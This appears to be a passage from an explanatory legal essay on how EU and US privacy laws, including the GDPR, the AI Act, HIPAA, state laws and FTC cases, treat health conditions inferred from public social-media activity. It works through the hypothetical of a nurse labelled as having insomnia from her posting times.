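The closest case to this example involved the British catalogue company Easylife. It treated customers who bought certain products, such as a jar opener or a dinner tray, as likely to have arthritis, then telephoned them to sell joint patches. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applying Britain's version of the GDPR, found that Easylife had done this to 145,400 people without their consent. The ICO treated the guesses as health data, even though many people with healthy joints own a dinner tray. It fined the company £1.35 million in 2022 and later agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000.

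### What counts as "manifestly made public"

In its Meta ruling, the CJEU narrowly interpreted the exception for public data, which anyone who collects tweets might hope to rely on. Visiting a website doesn't make the visit public, and clicking "Like" or "Share" makes that action public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, for instance in the settings, to let an unlimited number of people see it.

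Someone who deliberately keeps a public account and tweets "my insomnia is back" has probably made that statement public in this sense. The nurse published only the times of her posts, and the company drew the conclusion from them. Under the EDPB's guidelines, companies should consider whether the person published the sensitive fact or someone else inferred it.

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the court ruled in 2024 that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation to choose ads for him. Similarly, a tweet about insomnia probably wouldn't entitle a company to search the author's posting times for more evidence of it.

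### Seeing and contesting a profile

The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their data, including profiles, and for the source of anything they didn't supply. They can have inaccurate data corrected and unlawfully processed data erased. They can also object to profiling, and if the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must stop.

A prediction is hard to disprove, so the nurse would do better to demand erasure than correction. The company must erase a label it created unlawfully, even if the label is true.

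Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company generally can't make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone. If such a decision uses health data, it requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. These rules could help an applicant whom an employer rejected because of an insomnia score, but probably not someone who was shown a mattress ad.

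The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people more control over the data that go into a profile than over the conclusions that come out. They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

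- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person affected could then challenge the inference.

An insomnia label based on posting times would fail the reliability test on present evidence. The other two tests would matter more if the models improved, because an employer might have no legitimate reason to know how an applicant sleeps even if its guess were right. The proposal's weakness is that "acceptable" and "reasonable" leave a lot for regulators to decide, and companies would resist disclosing their methods. The EU has not adopted the proposal. The 2025 ruling gives people a right to an explanation of an inference, but it doesn't require the company to show that the inference was reasonable.

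### Advertising on platforms

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, goes further than the GDPR on advertising. Article 26 forbids platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses special category data, such as inferred insomnia, even with their consent. Article 28 bans ads based on profiling that uses any of a user's personal data if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Small companies are exempt from both bans.

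The bans cover ads that platforms show their own users. They don't cover an ad that a news site shows because a data broker has put the reader in an insomnia segment, although the GDPR still applies. They also don't stop a platform from recommending videos about sleeplessness.

Breaches can also be hard to find. Software may link scrolling at 3 a.m. with buying sleep supplements without recording the word "insomnia". Since the Meta ruling, lack of intent is no defence, but a regulator would still have to show that the data revealed something about health. LinkedIn provides some evidence that indirect targeting counts as using sensitive data. In 2024, after campaigners complained and the European Commission asked questions, it stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which can suggest their politics, religion or health.

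### Why the AI Act's emotion rules miss timestamps

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban may not cover software that scans employees' posts for signs of distress, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice.

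The Commission concludes in its 2025 guidelines that the ban does not cover analysing the content of written text, because text is not biometric. Typing rhythm is biometric, so an employer who infers sadness from it may break the ban. Insomnia is also outside the Act's definition of emotion, because the preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants or sets health-insurance prices is "high-risk" even if it uses only timestamps, so its provider must manage risks, check data quality and allow human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, by up to 16 months for uses such as these. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May 2026 EU governments confirmed a compromise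 amending the rules for high-risk systems.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft, leaked that month, would have removed much of the protection for inferred health data. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the draft limited special category data to information that "directly reveals" health, political views and the like. *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a description of this limit as a step back from the *Lindenapotheke* ruling.

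The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, illustrated the likely effect of the leaked draft with the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee regularly visits a clinic at lunchtime and infers that the employee has an illness. Under the draft, this inference would have lost its special protection, and the company could have kept it on file for decisions about promotion. The nurse's insomnia label would presumably also have lost its protection.

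The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

A new exception for artificial intelligence remained. Under the wording reproduced in CED (2026), a paper from the Council of European Dentists, companies could process special category data while developing or operating an AI system, provided they took measures to avoid collecting it. If they collected some anyway and removing it would take disproportionate effort, they could leave it in but would have to keep it out of the system's outputs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

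A paper by the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, says the exception should apply only where a company doesn't aim to process special category data, so a company that sets out to label people as having insomnia could not use it. It is harder to decide whether the exception should cover a general language model that was trained on millions of posts about sleeplessness and later infers, unprompted, that a user has insomnia. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that the exception would weaken protection for inferred data in large, opaque systems. A joint opinion from the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) asks for the exception's scope to be clearer and for safeguards throughout a system's life.

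The proposal would also have treated a person's request for access to their data, including a profile, as a possible abuse if they had a purpose other than protecting that data. A nurse who wanted her profile as evidence against an employer might have been refused. The EDPB and EDPS opposed using a person's purpose to define abuse.

The governments have since removed some of the Commission's changes. By March 2026 their first draft had dropped the new definition of personal data and the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. That position keeps the current definition of personal data and allows sensitive data to be used to train AI models, with new safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

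The Council's text also says more about when companies can rely on legitimate interests to use ordinary personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation" and says it would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including old posts and chats. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) is more cautious and notes that people would keep a right to object. Even if noyb is right, legitimate interests would give a company only the general legal basis that the GDPR requires. To infer insomnia, the company would still need an exception under Article 9.

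None of this is law yet, so Article 9 and the three rulings still apply unchanged. The Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In October, Rudl expected a position in February 2027. But in December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided.

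### American medical privacy law

The main American law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to certain holders of information: health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. It protects a record of insomnia in a hospital's files, but normally not one in an advertising company's files. A company that analyses social media posts would fall under HIPAA only in unusual cases, such as when a hospital hires it to study patients.

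In 2024 a Texas court rejected a broad approach to inference, even for hospitals. Federal officials had advised that a visitor's IP address, combined with a visit to a hospital's public page about an illness, could be protected health information if the person was looking into their own condition. The court struck that advice down, reasoning that a hospital can't tell whether a visitor is a patient, a student or a worried friend. In the pharmacy case, the CJEU also couldn't be sure who would take the medicines, but it decided that the orders were health data anyway.

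### State laws that name inferences

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, protects health information that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health. The Act expressly includes health information that a company derives from non-health data, by algorithms or any other means, and defines "collect" to include "infer". A company needs consent to collect this information unless it is necessary for something the consumer has asked for, and needs a signed authorisation to sell it.

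The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculated a "pregnancy prediction score" from people's shopping. The score is protected, although the shopping list alone generally isn't. This supports protecting an inference of "likely insomnia" too. Protection presumably doesn't depend on accuracy, since any prediction score will be wrong about some people, but no court is known to have decided that point.

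The Act excludes information that a person has lawfully made available to the general public, if it comes from government records or "widely distributed media". A company might argue that public tweets qualify. That argument is harder to make for the label, because the nurse never published it. She could sue under the state's consumer protection law, but she would have to show an injury to her business or property, and an unwanted mattress ad would be unlikely to count.

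Other states' definitions differ in ways that could decide the case:

| State | How the law treats an inferred condition |
|---|---|
| California | Counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, which people can ask to see |
| Colorado | Its rules cover "sensitive data inferences", including those about health |
| Maryland | Protects data that a company uses to identify someone's health status |
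| Indiana | Treats a health diagnosis as sensitive only if a healthcare provider made it |

California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company must disclose its inferences on request, even if it drew them from public information. Since August 2026, data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians make through a single state website, so people no longer need to know which of hundreds of brokers holds a label. Maryland's law has applied to companies' data processing since April 2026 and bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. Indiana's law, in effect since January 2026, would do little about the insomnia label because no doctor has diagnosed the nurse with anything.

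### Federal cases on mental-health data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, whether or not HIPAA applies. Its best-known mental-health case was against BetterHelp, an online therapy company that had promised to keep users' information private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave users' email addresses and answers from a health questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The email addresses alone showed who had sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in 2023. Cerebral, a telehealth company that the FTC accused of disclosing the data of nearly 3.2 million people, agreed to pay more than $7 million in 2024.

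Both companies had broken promises about information they received from people seeking treatment. The nurse has had no dealings with the advertising company, so it has made her no promises. The FTC's 2024 case against the location-data company Gravy Analytics is a closer precedent. The FTC alleged that the company acted unfairly by selling sensitive characteristics, including health decisions, that it had derived from people's movements. The comparison is limited because a phone's presence at a clinic is better evidence of a health problem than a tweet at 3 a.m., and because the case settled without a court testing the FTC's theory.

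The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell profiles for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible and to let people dispute them. The FTC applied this law to online profiles in 2012, when the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without meeting these requirements.

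A wrong label doesn't guarantee a successful lawsuit, though. The credit bureau TransUnion marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages over the false label, because a label that stayed in TransUnion's files had not caused the others concrete harm. By that standard, the nurse would have no federal claim for damages over an insomnia label that nobody outside the company had seen.

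### X's rules for developers

X's developer terms ban inferring users' health, with no exception for inferences that are wrong or based on public posts. But the terms are a contract between X and the developer, so the nurse can't normally enforce them.

There is little visible enforcement either. X (formerly Twitter) is not publicly known to have penalised a developer for inferring someone's health, though it may deal with such cases privately. In 2016 it cut off Geofeedia, which helped police monitor protesters, and in 2018 it restricted the babysitter-rating company Predictim, both times after public criticism. X's best-known lawsuits over data, against the data-collection company Bright Data and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concerned how the defendants had obtained posts.

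### The nurse's label under each set of rules

Suppose that the advertising company collected the nurse's public posts through X's developer service, never asked for her consent, and used the label to choose ads for her. The outcomes would probably be:

| Rules | Is the label protected as health data? | Does it matter that it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | No, though she can also demand its correction |
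| Digital Services Act | Yes, if a platform uses it to show her ads | No |
| AI Act's emotion rules | No, since they require biometric data | No |
| HIPAA | No, since the company isn't part of the healthcare system | No |
| Washington | Yes, unless a court accepts that public posts exempt it | Probably not |
| Indiana | No, since no healthcare provider made a diagnosis | No |
| FTC Act | Possibly, if the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive | Not decisive |
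| X's developer terms | Yes, but only X can enforce them | No |

More rules apply if the company sells the label to a hospital where she has applied for a day job. In the EU, the hospital couldn't let software alone reject her based on the label unless she explicitly consented or a specific law allowed it. In the United States, the seller would have to meet the accuracy rules for reports to employers, and the hospital would have to show her the report before rejecting her because of it.

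The hospital might also violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protects people whose employer wrongly believes they have an impairment, unless the supposed impairment is both minor and expected to last six months or less. The nurse could have a claim because the hospital believed a false label, but she would first have to find out that it had acted because of that label.
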